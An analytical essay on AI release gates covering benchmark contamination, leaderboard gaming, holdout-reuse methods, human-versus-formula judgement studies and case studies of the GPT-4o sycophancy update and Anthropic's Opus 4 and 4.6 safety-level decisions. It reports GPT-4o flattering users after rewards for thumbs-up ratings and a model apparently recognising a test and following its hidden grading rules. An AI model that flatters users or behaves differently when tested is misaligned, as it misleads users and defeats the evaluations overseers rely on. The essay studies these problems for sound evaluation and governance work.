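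A team that trains twenty versions of a model and submits the highest scorer also benefits from luck, even if it tests each version only once. If all twenty have a true success rate of 80% and their errors are independent, the best will score about 86% on 133 questions.

Something similar happened on Chatbot Arena, a public leaderboard that ranks models by asking visitors which of two anonymous answers they prefer. *The Leaderboard Illusion* (Singh, Nan and colleagues, 2025) found that the site let a few companies test many versions privately and publish only the score they liked. Meta tested 27 versions before releasing Llama 4. To measure the advantage, the researchers submitted two identical copies of one model. The copies scored 1052 and 1069, a gap within the margin of error, but four other models ranked between them. Two different versions of a larger model scored 1059 and 1097, with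 nine models between them. Some of the researchers work at Cohere, which competes with the companies they criticise, but that doesn't explain the gap between the identical copies.

### Training towards the test, and on it

Training can raise a score without making the model much better at anything else. Singh and colleagues trained versions of a model on the same amount of data but varied the share that came from Chatbot Arena. Increasing that share from zero to 70% raised the win rate on ArenaHard, a test made of similar questions, from 23.5% to 49.9%, with limited benefit on other tasks. User approval can mislead in the same way, as OpenAI found after it rewarded GPT-4o for thumbs-up ratings.

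Small changes to a familiar test can expose this. *Benchleaking Is Accelerating* (2026) compares results on 89 programming tasks with results on versions that have different requirements or starting code. The model Kimi K3.1 Pro succeeded in 83.8% of attempts at the originals and 68.0% at the altered versions. A gate set at 80% would have passed it on the originals and blocked it on the altered versions. Part of the drop may be because the altered tasks are harder. Xiao and Cheng (2026), in *Contamination Inflates Scores but Rarely Reorders Large Language Model Leaderboards*, found that rewording a common-sense test called HellaSwag lowered models' scores by about 21 points even when nobody had deliberately trained them on it.

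Test questions sometimes end up in the training data, often by accident, because developers train on huge collections of text that may include published tests. *LLM Benchmark Datasets Should Be Contamination-Resistant* (2026) cites an audit that found significant contamination for Meta's Llama 2 in over 16% of MMLU, a widely used knowledge test. Researchers can estimate the effect of a leak by writing a new test of the same kind and comparing scores. *EsoLang-Bench* (2026) cites one such comparison, in which some models did up to 8% worse on new school mathematics problems than on the published ones.

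The leak can be much worse. *Benchleaking Is Accelerating* gave test questions to four base models, which have not yet been trained to hold conversations, and let them keep writing after they had answered. Baidu's ERNIE-5.5-Flash-Base then wrote out the next questions in the test with their answers, including a spelling mistake from the original. It reproduced 96% of the problems in HumanEval, a programming test, and 80% of those in GSM8K, a mathematics test. Counting every leaked question as wrong lowered its average over 20 tests from 85.17 to 68.55 and moved it from first to last of the four. The lower figure is not an estimate of the model's real ability, because the model could probably have solved some of the leaked questions anyway and may have memorised others without writing them out.

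A model may also behave differently when it recognises a test. In 2026, researchers edited a task from a known test to contradict the test's hidden grading rules, and found that Kimi K3.1 kept applying those rules.

### Changing the test or the threshold

An organisation can lower its standard openly by moving the threshold, or less visibly, even by accident, by replacing the test. In *Do ImageNet Classifiers Generalize to ImageNet?*, Recht, Roelofs and colleagues (2019) built a new version of ImageNet, a well-known test of how well models identify what is in a photograph. They followed the original procedure as closely as they could, but models scored 11 to 14 percentage points lower on the new version, with one falling from 82.9% to 72.2%.

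The new accuracy was roughly 1.11 times the old accuracy minus 20.2 points, so a threshold of 80% on the old test corresponds to about 69% on the new one. An organisation that switched tests and kept the threshold at 80% would block every model in the study. A threshold of 65% would lower the standard, although anyone who saw only the new test might think it was strict.

The remedy is to run both tests on the same models before switching, and to set the new threshold before anyone knows how the next candidate scores on the new test. The same applies when the test software changes, which made a large difference to Astra's score on ARC-AGI-3.

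### Limiting what a test gives away

Every time developers see a score, they learn something about the test. In *The Ladder*, Blum and Hardt (2015) show how to exploit this in machine-learning competitions, where teams submit predictions without seeing the correct answers. An attacker submits many sets of random yes-or-no guesses, keeps the sets that score above 50%, and combines them by majority vote. Each remaining set matches the hidden answers slightly more often than chance, and the vote adds up these small advantages. The combined guesses climb the leaderboard but are no better than coin flips on other data.

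The *Ladder mechanism* defends against overfitting to a leaderboard by reporting a new score only if it beats the team's previous best by more than a fixed step. Suppose the step is one percentage point and the team's best accuracy so far is 80%. If the next model scores 80.6%, the leaderboard still shows 80%. If it scores 81.7%, the leaderboard shows 82%, because the Ladder also rounds to the nearest step. Accuracy can't exceed 100%, so a team can see at most about a hundred improvements however often it submits, and it learns nothing from small accidental gains.

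With *k* submissions and *n* test examples, the attack can make an ordinary leaderboard's error grow with the square root of *k*/*n*. The Ladder's error grows at most with the cube root of (log *k*)/*n*. Going from 100 submissions to 10,000 multiplies the ordinary leaderboard's error by ten and the Ladder's limit by only about 1.26. The Ladder's limit holds for a single participant. *Toward a Better Understanding of Leaderboard* (2015) shows that the number of test examples needed grows in proportion to the number of accounts, so a company that gives five teams a Ladder each may need about five times as many test examples.

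Dwork, Feldman and colleagues (2015), in *Generalization in Adaptive Data Analysis and Holdout Reuse*, describe a *reusable holdout*. A holdout is test data kept apart from the training data, and here developers can query it only through a program called Thresholdout. When they ask how accurate a model is, Thresholdout measures accuracy on both sets of data. If the two figures are close, it returns the training figure, so the developers learn only that the holdout roughly agrees. If the figures differ by more than a set margin, the model has probably fitted quirks of the training data. Thresholdout then returns the holdout figure with random noise added and deducts one from a fixed budget. It stops answering when the budget runs out. It also varies the margin randomly, which makes it harder to work out the holdout figure by trying slightly different models.

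"The reusable holdout" reports a test of Thresholdout, a method for reusing holdout data, on random labels, which no model can predict with better than 50% accuracy. An analyst picked 500 variables that seemed to match the labels in both the training data and the holdout, then built a model from them. An ordinary holdout put the model's accuracy at over 63%, because the analyst had already used it to choose the variables. Thresholdout's estimate was accurate to within about four points.

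A release gate may need only a yes or no, and for such cases Dwork and colleagues propose SparseValidate, which limits both the number of questions and the number of failures. The limit on failures helps because a long run of passes reveals very little. A series of 32 pass-or-fail results has 2³² (about 4.3 billion) possible outcomes, but only 529 of them contain two or fewer failures. In the formula Renggli and colleagues use for their gate, with an error of five points, replacing the test after the second failure would cut the labels needed from 6,279 to about 3,100.

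The safest approach is a fresh test for every candidate, but it is expensive. *Quantitative Overfitting Management for Human-in-the-loop ML Application Development with ease.ml/meter* (2019) gives the total number of labels for *T* candidates as

*T* ln(2*T*/*δ*)/(2*ε*²),

where *ε* is the tolerated error and *δ* the permitted chance of exceeding it. With the same error and reliability as before, 32 candidates need about 85,600 labels. For a bank this may cost little, because customers report new frauds every week anyway. A frontier company would have to pay specialists to write and check the questions.

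Keeping a test private allows it to be reused, but the questions don't always stay secret. Singh and colleagues point out that a company that serves its own model to Chatbot Arena can collect every question the model receives there. A developer can also collect the questions an outside tester sends to its servers. Writing new questions helps less if they resemble the old ones. *Peeking Behind Closed Doors* (2025) warns that models can overfit to the formats and subjects popular with Chatbot Arena's users, even though those users write their own questions.

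Singh and colleagues recommend a simpler limit on testing for Chatbot Arena. Each company could test perhaps three private versions at a time, and the site would permanently publish every score. Readers could then see how many attempts the winning score took, although luck could still affect it.

### Why reuse has done less harm than theory predicts

Ordinary developers seem to do much less damage than a determined cheat could do with these attacks. Roelofs, Fridovich-Keil and colleagues (2019), in *A Meta-Analysis of Overfitting in Machine Learning*, studied 120 competitions on Kaggle, a site that shows participants their scores on one part of the test and uses another part for the final ranking. Some competitions received tens of thousands of submissions, but scores on the two parts generally matched. Even among the best entries, overfitting typically inflated accuracy by less than one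 point. Most of the exceptions had tests that were very small or that the organisers had split badly. The researchers suggest 10,000 examples as a reasonable minimum test size.

Recht and colleagues reached a similar conclusion about ImageNet, which researchers had used for nearly a decade, by testing models on new photographs. The models ranked in almost the same order as on the original test. If years of tuning had produced false progress, the newest models should have lost the most accuracy, but they lost slightly less than older ones. Recht and colleagues concluded that accuracy fell because the new photographs were a little harder.

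One explanation, from Blum and Hardt, is that developers are in effect running the Ladder themselves if they use a test only to check whether the latest model is clearly better than the last.

Even deliberate tuning on the test may do little harm. Fregonara, Viering and van Gemert (2026), in *On Hyperparameter Tuning on the Test Set*, trained 36,000 small models and used test scores to choose the best of every 30 training settings. This inflated accuracy in every comparison, but in 35 of 40 the gain was smaller than the normal variation between runs. Only two of the 40 changed rank when every model got this advantage, but 18 did when one model got it and its rivals didn't. The harm is rarer still in ordinary searches, which choose settings on separate validation data. *Overtuning in Hyperparameter Optimization* (2025) found none in about 60% of them.

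This is good evidence that people can reuse a large test honestly, but conditions are worse at many release gates. With 10,000 questions, the best score among twenty equally good models is inflated by less than one point by chance, compared with about six points on Maiorano's 133. Kaggle's participants also knew that unseen data would decide the winner, so overfitting to the visible scores could only hurt them, whereas a product team whose model passes a gate may never face a second test. Nobody on Kaggle had the answers, but when test questions leak into a model's training data, the answers often leak with them.

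The reassuring studies also mostly compare rankings, while a gate with a fixed threshold depends on the score itself. Xiao and Cheng ranked 47 public models on original and reworded questions and got almost the same order, with a correlation of 0.997 and no model moving more than three places. Their method could detect cheating, since a model that researchers had deliberately trained on GSM8K's test questions fell 17 places on the reworded version. If leaked questions raise all models' scores equally, the ranking stays the same, but every model may clear a threshold it should have missed.

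Leaks don't always help models equally, however. The 47 models come from older families, such as Llama 2 and Qwen1.5. When researchers discounted leaked questions for the four newer models in *Benchleaking Is Accelerating*, two lost about 1.5 points or less, one lost 5 and ERNIE lost 16.6. ERNIE had the highest published average of the four, so a bank choosing by that average would have picked the model with the worst leak.

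### How people game a sign-off

A committee without a threshold gives developers no score to aim at, but it depends on what they show it. Suppose a team runs ten independent tests on a substandard model that has a 28% chance of passing each one. It will pass about three. If the team presents only those three, the committee sees a perfect record and cannot discover the other seven results by reading more carefully. Singh and colleagues found the same kind of selection on Chatbot Arena, where it affected a ranking rather than a release decision. The committee can protect itself by agreeing on the list of tests before the team runs them and asking for every result.

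Capability thresholds create a different incentive. Under Anthropic's old policy, crossing one could trigger expensive protections or even a pause, so the company had a reason not to declare a threshold crossed, which could give a misleading picture of the risk. Williams and Freund report that Anthropic gave this as one reason for rewriting the policy in February 2026. They don't claim that Anthropic acted on this incentive, but it could influence a decision without anyone hiding a result. When a test is ambiguous, staff can ask for another study or read the threshold's wording strictly, and either choice may be reasonable on its own.

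The old policy's escape clause, which let Anthropic lower its protections to keep up with rivals, had the same weakness. Williams and Freund argue that relying on the clause would have rewarded the company for calling the additional risk small even when it wasn't.

The new policy makes it easier to declare that a model has crossed a threshold, but the declaration has fewer consequences. Some incentive to avoid declaring remains, because crossing the threshold for automated research can make outside review compulsory. OpenAI's handling of Astra fits the same explanation, since the company could declare that the model had reached the Critical level and still launch it. A single case can't show that the company was candid because the declaration had fewer consequences.

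If an automatic rule replaced the committee, this incentive would shift to the people who run the tests, who could use weak prompts or stop after one attempt.

### What a reviewer can catch

A human reviewer can catch retries, discarded candidates, dropped questions and lowered thresholds because they happen outside the model, where the pipeline can record them. The reviewer needs the complete log, including failed runs, and enough independence to ask why the test changed a week before launch. An automatic gate can limit the number of attempts, but a person can better judge whether a "new" candidate is the old one with a trivial change.

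Leaked questions and training towards the test are much harder to spot by reading results, because a memorised answer looks like a good one. ERNIE scored 100% on HumanEval, which might make a reviewer suspicious, but a strong model could also reach that score without a leak or training towards the test. To find out which happened, someone has to write new questions or alter the old ones, then check that the changes haven't simply made them harder. Even a comparison with reworded questions can miss a leak. When Xiao and Cheng examined models trained on the reworded versions, that comparison caught none of them, and only newly written questions exposed the problem. If models can recognise a test, evaluators also need one that the models can't easily distinguish from ordinary use.

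When a company would rather not know whether its model has crossed a threshold, someone who loses nothing by declaring it crossed has to see the evidence before the release and be able to ask for more. A better test or an internal reviewer is not enough.

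## Whether people's judgement improves on a fixed rule

A reviewer who notices that test questions have leaked can stop a bad candidate model that the gate would have passed. But a reviewer who can overrule the gate can also stop good models or release bad ones, so this power helps only if the reviewer is right often enough. There is little direct evidence on this from model releases, but psychologists and economists have compared people with formulas in clinics, courts and hiring offices since the 1950s.

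### Experts against formulas

In 1954 the psychologist Paul Meehl published *Clinical Versus Statistical Prediction*, a review of about twenty studies that compared experts' predictions with those of a simple formula. The experts predicted outcomes such as how well students would do in training or whether parolees would reoffend. In all but one of the studies, the formula did about as well as the experts or better.

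*Clinical Versus Mechanical Prediction* (Grove et al., 2000) combined 136 studies of health and behaviour and found that formulas were about 10% more accurate than experts on average. Depending on the method of analysis, the formula was clearly better in 33–47% of the studies and the experts in 6–16%, with the rest close to a tie. More experienced experts were still less accurate than the formulas. Experts did relatively worse when they had interview material, although many people would expect an interview to be their main advantage.

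The formulas can be simple. Most multiply each measurement by a weight and add up the results, with weights chosen to fit past cases. In *The Robust Beauty of Improper Linear Models in Decision Making* (1979), Robyn Dawes argued that even formulas with crude weights usually predict better than expert intuition. In one example, an admissions committee's ratings of graduate students correlated only 0.19 with the ratings teachers later gave the same students, while a formula that weighted the students' qualifications equally correlated 0.48.

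Dawes also tried to predict whether couples were happy by subtracting how often they argued from how often they had sex. According to *The surprising power of simple predictions* (Harford, 2026), this rule was right about all 12 unhappy couples in a colleague's data and 28 of the 30 happy ones. The sample is small, and a person still had to choose which two things to count. People are often good at choosing what to measure but much less good at combining the measurements consistently. An automatic gate divides the work this way, with people choosing the metrics and a program applying them.

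### What happens when people overrule a score

Meehl compared experts with a formula, whereas a release reviewer normally sees the score and decides whether to follow it. Hoffman, Kahn and Li (*Discretion in Hiring*, 2015) studied this kind of decision at 15 firms that had begun testing applicants for simple service jobs, comparable to data entry or call-centre work. The test rated each applicant green, yellow or red, but managers could still hire whomever they preferred. Half of the workers left within about 99 days, so retention mattered a great deal to the firms. Workers hired with the help of the test stayed about 25% longer.

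The researchers then measured how often each of 445 managers made an exception by hiring a lower-rated applicant ahead of a higher-rated one. Suppose a manager has ten green and ten yellow applicants for five jobs, and hires four greens and one yellow. The yellow was hired ahead of six greens, which counts as six exceptions. The most possible was 5 × 10 = 50, if the manager had hired five yellows, so the exception rate is 6/50, or 12%. The average rate was 22%. Managers whose rate was one standard deviation higher hired workers who stayed for 6–7% less time.

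A good manager might make exceptions only when the green applicants are unusually weak. To check this, Hoffman and colleagues looked at applicants whom a manager passed over one month and hired later. Greens stayed about 14% longer than the reds hired ahead of them and 4% longer than the yellows, though the 4% difference could be due to chance. They also found no sign that managers who made more exceptions hired more productive workers. The data don't include job offers, so some apparent exceptions may be cases where a green applicant turned the job down.

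Angelova, Dobbie and Yang (2023), in *Algorithmic Recommendations and Human Discretion*, found a similar pattern among judges, with important exceptions. They examined 37,855 bail cases in a large American city, where a program estimated each defendant's risk of missing a court date or being arrested again before trial, then recommended release or detention. The 62 judges overruled the program in 18% of cases, including more than half of those in which it recommended detention.

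A strict judge releases few people who go on to misbehave, even if the judge is bad at predicting who will. The researchers therefore compared each judge with the program at the same release rate. For a judge who released 80% of defendants, they asked what would have happened if the court had instead released the 80% with the lowest risk scores. Some of those people had stayed in jail, so nobody knew how they would have behaved if released. But the court assigned judges more or less at random, so the researchers could estimate the missing outcomes from similar defendants whom more lenient judges had released.

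On average, the judges' overrides raised the rate of misconduct by 2.4 percentage points, or 15%. About 90% of judges did worse than the program when they overruled it, and nearly 70% would have done better by tossing a coin. The remaining 10% did better than the program. They had about as much experience as the other judges and overruled the program about as often, in similar cases, but they seem to have made better use of information the program didn't have. In a survey, they put more weight on defendants' mental health, drug problems and finances, while the others put more weight on demographic factors such as race.

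An organisation would ideally let only its best reviewers overrule a gate, but it may struggle to identify them. Even with an average of about 610 cases per judge, the estimates for individual judges were generally too imprecise to show which ones were good.

Overrides that only make a decision stricter can look better than they are. Assamidanov and Powell (2023), in *Striking a Balance*, found that parolees reoffended less when officers supervised them more closely than a risk score recommended. But closer supervision may reduce crime whichever parolees the officers pick, just as rejecting release candidates at random would prevent some bad releases. The finding may therefore be weaker support than it seems for letting people stop a candidate that has passed a gate but not release one that has failed.

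### When people and AI do better together

These studies used a fairly simple score as the gate. Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone (2024), in *When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?*, pooled 370 results from 106 experiments with AI systems, nearly all of which left the final decision to a person. To compare different tasks, they measured differences in standard deviations. People with AI did better than people alone by 0.64 standard deviations, but worse by 0.23 than either the person or the AI alone, whichever was better.

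The result depended heavily on whether people or the AI did better alone. When people did better, the combination beat both by 0.46. When the AI did better, adding a person made the result worse by 0.54. One team used the same set-up for several tasks and got these results.

| Task | People alone | AI alone | Together |
|---|---|---|---|
| Identifying birds in pictures | 81% | 73% | 90% |
| Spotting fake hotel reviews | 55% | 73% | 69% |

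Vaccaro and colleagues suggest that people who are good at a task are also better at knowing when to trust themselves. If so, a company should find out how well its reviewers judge releases without the gate before letting them overrule it.

Most of the people in these experiments had little chance to improve. Berger, Burton and colleagues (2026), in *Human learning is an understudied but promising lever for boosting human–AI synergy*, found that only ten of the 74 papers behind the analysis included experiments in which participants learned the right answers. With this feedback, people and AI together did slightly better than the better of the two alone, by 0.12, and without it they did worse, by 0.17. Neither figure is clearly different from zero, and the studies differed in other ways, but it makes sense that people can't learn when to overrule a machine if they never find out which was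 right.

Another approach is to collect the two verdicts separately and combine them by a rule. The Max Planck Society's *Human–AI collectives make the most accurate medical diagnoses* describes a study of more than 40,000 diagnoses in which mixed groups of doctors and AI systems were more accurate than either alone, because they made different mistakes. A company could apply this method by having reviewers record their verdicts before they see the gate's. Maiorano's raters and gate also caught different faults, so combining their verdicts may improve release decisions too.

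### Accepting the machine's verdict

*Automation bias* is the tendency to accept an automated result despite reasons to doubt it. Reviewers who see that a candidate has passed every gate may stop looking for faults, in which case their sign-off adds little.

A randomised trial from 2025, *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians*, tested 44 doctors in Pakistan who had completed 20 hours of training in using AI critically. Each doctor diagnosed six written cases and could choose whether to consult ChatGPT's suggestions. For half of the doctors, three of the six suggestions contained deliberate errors. Those doctors scored 73.3% on average, compared with 84.9% for the others.

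Experience only partly protects people from being misled by wrong automated suggestions. A 2026 review, *Augmentation or erosion?*, describes an experiment in which 27 radiologists read mammograms with suggestions they believed came from an AI product. When the suggestion was wrong, the share of mammograms rated correctly fell from 82.3% to 45.5% among very experienced radiologists and from 79.7% to 19.8% among inexperienced ones.

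Other results are less alarming. Rosbach, Ammeling and colleagues (2026), in *Stuck on Suggestions*, asked 28 pathology experts to estimate the share of tumour cells in images, first alone and then, at least two weeks later, with AI. The AI made them more accurate overall, but about 7% of the time they replaced a correct estimate with a wrong one. Time pressure didn't make this more common, but it made the errors larger. Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin (2026), in *What is Human in Judgment?*, asked 236 cadets at the US military academy to identify a target, then gave them advice from a program or a human analyst. The cadets used the advice more sensibly than members of the public of similar age and education, possibly because of their training.

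Automation bias also seems to depend on whether people care about the task. *Survey for Categorising Explainable AI Studies Using Data Analysis Task Frameworks* (2025) counted nine studies that found the bias and four that didn't. All four used experts on tasks that matched their own work, while many of the others paid online workers to judge subjects they knew nothing about. Release reviewers are closer to the experts, but a check that takes days may still discourage them. In an experiment described in the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, 2,784 participants corrected fewer AI errors when doing so took extra effort.

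A reliable gate may make the problem worse. Kahn and colleagues cite research in which people made more of these errors with a consistently accurate system than with one whose accuracy varied. Maiorano's gate promoted 36 of 38 builds, so a reviewer who had watched it would have had little reason to examine the next build closely.

Reviewers may also follow a gate because it protects them from blame. The economist Albright studied a period when bail judges received recommendations in some cases but not others, and found that lenient recommendations increased lenient decisions by 30–40% in borderline cases. One explanation is that a judge who follows a recommendation is blamed less if the defendant reoffends. This weakens the argument that sign-off makes somebody accountable. A committee can likewise point to good test scores when only a few testers are uneasy, as happened with OpenAI's GPT-4o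 update.

A company can measure automation bias among its reviewers by occasionally giving them a candidate with a known fault that the gate doesn't detect. If they approve it as readily as any other, their review adds little.

### The broken leg

The best argument for overrides comes from Meehl himself. Suppose a formula predicts from a man's habits that he will almost certainly go to the cinema on Friday. Someone who knows that he broke his leg this morning should ignore the formula. Its designers had no reason to include something as rare as a broken leg, but the injury means he won't go.

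Release decisions also have broken-leg cases, in which a person knows a decisive fact that the rule doesn't account for. The bank might learn on Monday morning that its card processor changed the format of its payment data over the weekend. The candidate passed the gate on last week's data but will misread every payment from today. No sensible person would release it just because it had passed.

But people also see broken legs where there are none. Suppose a gate makes the right decision on 90% of ordinary candidates, but ten in every 1,000 candidates are exceptions like the bank's, which it always gets wrong. A reviewer spots all ten but also overrules the gate on 90 ordinary candidates that merely look unusual. This corrects the ten exceptions and, by luck, nine of the gate's ordinary mistakes, but turns 81 correct decisions into wrong ones, for a net increase of 62 wrong decisions. With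 ten real exceptions, overruling the gate on more than about twelve ordinary candidates does more harm than good.

If a false pass and a false fail are equally harmful, overrides generally help only when they are right more than half the time. When a false pass does more harm, it takes less evidence to justify stopping a candidate that has passed than releasing one that has failed.

People find too many exceptions to a rule partly because every case has something unusual about it, and it is easy to explain afterwards why that detail matters. The weaker judges in Angelova and colleagues' study gave too much weight to whether a defendant lived in another state, which predicted little. They were also more likely to detain low-risk defendants after hearing a case in which another defendant had been arrested for a serious violent crime while on bail. A release committee could easily react the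 same way to last month's embarrassing launch. A team that wants to launch will also look much harder for reasons to excuse a failure than for reasons to doubt a pass.

To count as a "broken leg" that justifies overriding the gate, a reason must be a specific fact that a second person can check, such as the processor's notice about the new format, and not just a feeling that the candidate is better than its score. If the same reason would apply to many other candidates, it belongs in the gate as a metric.

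### Which releases resemble the studies

The bank's weekly update closely resembles the cases in these studies. The bank makes the same decision each week using the same metrics, and customers eventually report the frauds that the model missed. The bank also has an advantage over the court because it can run a rejected candidate in a shadow deployment and see how it would have scored real payments, while nobody can observe what a detained defendant would have done.

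A bank can test its reviewers by tracking how often their overrides are right. It needs about 47 overrides to distinguish a reviewer who is right 70% of the time from one who is right half of the time, with a 5% chance of a false alarm and a 20% chance of missing the difference. If the reviewer overrules the gate in 18% of decisions, as often as the bail judges did, one model with weekly release decisions would take five years to produce that many overrides, while twenty such models would take about three months. Until the bank has enough overrides, the studies suggest that it should follow the gate unless somebody can identify a decisive fact that the gate doesn't take into account.

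A frontier company that released four models a year would need about 65 years. Even then, it would have trouble telling which decisions were right, because the worst outcomes are rare. Suppose a careless committee approves models that each carry a 2% risk of disaster, and a careful one keeps the risk to 0.2%. The careless committee has an 82% chance of avoiding disaster over ten releases, compared with 98% for the careful one. A company therefore can't learn much from a good record about which kind of committee it has.

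The formulas in these studies also differ from a release threshold because they had been checked against past outcomes. The hiring test used questions that had predicted how well earlier workers did, and the court's program had been tested on past defendants. Nobody can check a threshold for biological weapons against past catastrophes. Such a threshold is itself an earlier expert judgement written down as a number, and the tests behind it may be out of date by the next release. Research on well-tested formulas doesn't show that this kind of threshold would do better than a committee.

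The goals also differ. The bail judges had a single legal objective, so Angelova and colleagues could treat a higher rate of misconduct at the same release rate as a mistake. A frontier company also has to weigh a model's potential benefits to users, and a committee that departs from a threshold for that reason may still have predicted the danger correctly. Hoffman and colleagues warn that managers' knowledge may be more useful in complex jobs than in the simple ones they studied. They cite research in which expert reviewers of scientific proposals found information about quality that CVs and other numerical measures did not capture.

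But none of this shows that frontier committees have good judgement. Berger and colleagues point out that people find it hard to learn when feedback is late or noisy, and a frontier committee's feedback is both. Its members can get some practice by predicting things they will soon find out, such as how many ways around the safeguards outsiders will discover in the first month after release.

Dawes's equal weights may also be useful here because they don't require past outcomes. Before any discussion, each member could rate how thoroughly the tests looked for dangerous abilities, how well the safeguards withstood attack and how quickly the company would notice misuse. The committee would add up the ratings and compare the total with a minimum set in advance, and anyone who wanted to overrule the result would have to name a fact that others could check. This would make the committee more consistent,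 but it wouldn't help with a danger that none of the ratings covered.

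## Release decisions at AI companies, case by case

Frontier companies don't publish how often their committees turn out to be right, but they have explained a few of their decisions in some detail. These aren't a fair sample, because each company chose which decisions to explain and which results to include, and reporters tend to look into the ones that went wrong. When an automatic gate stops a bad candidate model, the team fixes the fault and nobody outside hears about it. Committees also rarely announce that they have sent a model back for more training. The cases can show why a particular decision went well or badly, but not which method fails more often.

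### GPT-4o, April 2025

In the spring of 2025, OpenAI was preparing an update to GPT-4o, ChatGPT's default model. *What OpenAI Did when ChatGPT users lost touch with reality* (Hill and Valentino-DeVries, 2025), which draws on interviews with more than 40 current and former employees, describes how the company chose the new version. Engineers built many versions, kept the handful that scored highest on tests of intelligence and safety, and tried those on some of ChatGPT's users. One version, known internally as HH, stood out because users preferred its answers and were more likely to come back to it every day.

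HH did well on these measures partly because of its main fault, sycophancy. It told users what they wanted to hear, and people tend to like that. OpenAI thinks the sycophancy came from a combination of changes that had each looked beneficial alone, including a new training signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. Together, the changes weakened the main training signal, which had been limiting the sycophancy.

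Before the launch, OpenAI's Model Behavior team, which is responsible for ChatGPT's tone, tested HH by hand. A member of the team told the reporters that it had found HH "off", too eager to keep the conversation going and too full of praise. OpenAI says that its hands-on testing hadn't explicitly flagged sycophancy, and that some testers were more worried about the change in tone and style. But three employees told the reporters that the team had set up a Slack channel to discuss sycophancy. If so, the company had a specific fault to investigate.

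OpenAI says it had to decide whether to hold back an update with good results only because some expert testers had subjective doubts. It launched the update because the users who had tried it liked it, and later said this was "the wrong call". Nick Turley, the head of ChatGPT, was overseeing the update, but OpenAI's account doesn't name who made the final decision.

Users complained right away, and OpenAI returned to the previous version, from late March. A rollback works only if the previous version was good, and this one was also too flattering. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, admitted that "the last couple of" updates had this problem, but the company didn't want to go back further and lose the March version's gains in maths, science and coding.

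The reporters also found nearly 50 cases in which people had mental health crises while talking to ChatGPT, and three of those people died. HH was in general use for only a few days, so it probably doesn't explain most of these cases, but they suggest how much harm a flattering model might do.

An automatic gate would have released HH too. OpenAI's release process included no test for sycophancy, although Anthropic had developed one in 2022, and HH's other results were good. The only evidence against the update came from people, and the people who could have stopped it deferred to the metrics. The case is therefore poor evidence for automatic gates, but it is also weak evidence for human sign-off, since a reviewer who never rejects a model with good scores adds nothing to the gate.

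OpenAI began adding sycophancy tests to its release process. It also promised to treat problems with a model's personality, reliability or honesty as reasons to block a launch, even when the evidence was only qualitative and user tests looked good. The first change is easy to check, but for the second, OpenAI didn't specify how much concern it takes to block a launch. Testers who objected to every update would have been right about HH, but they would also have blocked every good update. OpenAI hasn't said how often its testers' doubts prove unfounded. GPT-4o had about five major updates in its first year. At that rate, even with one override per update, it would take more than nine years to collect the 47 overrides that the bank needed to judge its reviewer.

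Commercial pressure could also make the promise harder to keep. In October 2025, Turley told staff that OpenAI's newer, safer model wasn't connecting with users, and linked to a memo with a goal of increasing daily users by 5% by the end of the year. HH had won its user test partly because people came back to it each day.

### Claude Opus 4, May 2025

Anthropic released Claude Opus 4 before determining whether the model could give enough help with chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons to cross the capability threshold for stronger safeguards. The company's tests had cleared its previous model, Claude Sonnet 3.7, according to Anthropic's *Activating AI Safety Level 3 Protections* (2025).

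When Anthropic launched Sonnet 3.7, its staff warned that a model in the near future might need the next level of protection, AI Safety Level 3 (ASL-3). Anthropic's *Activating ASL3 protections* presents the decision to apply that level to Opus 4 as the company's own and doesn't name an individual. Anthropic released the model with programs that monitor requests and answers and block a narrow class of material on chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. It also put in place more than 100 security measures to prevent theft of the model's weights, including a limit on how fast data can leave the company's secure computers, since a thief would have to copy a very large file. Anthropic could remove or adjust the protections if further tests showed that Opus 4 was below the threshold for ASL-3.

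Anthropic's policy at the time made this easier because it required stronger protections until staff showed that a model was far enough below the threshold. A program could apply that rule once someone decided that the evidence was inconclusive.

Caution also had fairly minor drawbacks, because Anthropic could add safeguards to Opus 4 without stopping its release. Unnecessary safeguards use some extra computing power and block some legitimate questions. The company could therefore add them without settling whether the model had crossed the threshold. This also gave it time to test and improve the safeguards before it was sure it needed them.

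### Claude Opus 4.6, February 2026

Nine months later, Anthropic had to decide whether Claude Opus 4.6 needed the next level, AI Safety Level 4. The question was whether the model could fully automate the work of an entry-level AI researcher. Anthropic had chosen threshold scores on a set of research tasks, and could easily rule this out if a model scored below them. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) reported that Opus 4.6 had "roughly reached" these thresholds. *When the evaluator becomes the evaluated* reports that an experimental set-up achieved a 427-fold speed-up on one task. The threshold was 100-fold, and Anthropic associated a 300-fold speed-up with about 40 hours of expert work. A passage quoted in lifearchitect's *The Memo* (2026) adds that Opus 4.6 had saturated most of the automated tests, so they no longer helped to rule out the danger.

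Anthropic relied mainly on staff's impressions of Opus 4.6 and a survey of 16 employees. The key question was whether the model, with modest improvements to the software around it, could replace an entry-level researcher within three months. Eleven employees said this was unlikely, and five gave other answers. Anthropic contacted those five and reported that they had either been thinking of a different or easier threshold, or had become more pessimistic on reflection. Employees' estimates of how much the model raised productivity ranged from 30% to 700%, with a median of 100%. People who disagree that much about the model's current usefulness may not be very good at judging how close it is to being able to replace a researcher.

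The testing organisation METR later examined this evidence in its *Review of “Risks from automated R&D” section in the Anthropic Risk Report* (2026) and found that the lowest answer available in the survey was "unlikely", defined as a chance below 50%. An employee who put the chance at 40% had to choose the same answer as one who put it at 1%. Even a unanimous "unlikely" would therefore have been weak reassurance. If wrongly clearing the model were nine times as harmful as wrongly restricting it, Anthropic would need to know that the chance was below 10%, which the survey couldn't establish.

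METR also thought the survey's wording might encourage reassuring answers, since one heading referred to abilities "that we don't expect to see". The follow-up could have skewed the results in the same direction, because Anthropic questioned only the employees whose answers implied a higher risk. METR saw summaries of these conversations and had no reason to think that Anthropic had applied strong pressure. But one of the five never directly answered the question, so METR objected to Anthropic's statement that none of the participants believed the model met the threshold.

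The Responsible Scaling Officer and the chief executive decided to release Opus 4.6 under Level 3. Anthropic's voluntary report on sabotage risks fulfilled a promise it had made when it released the previous Opus model, so that it could comply with its policy without relying on a difficult and subjective assessment. As with Opus 4, a precaution made the decision depend less on an uncertain judgement.

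METR agreed with Anthropic that there was very little risk of a catastrophe from Opus 4.6 automating research, but it didn't think Anthropic's evidence was enough to establish this. METR would probably have disagreed with the conclusion if it had seen only the original risk report. It was persuaded partly by its own tests and partly by months of use without any credible report of the model automating an important scientific field. Anthropic couldn't have had the evidence from those months when it decided to release the model.

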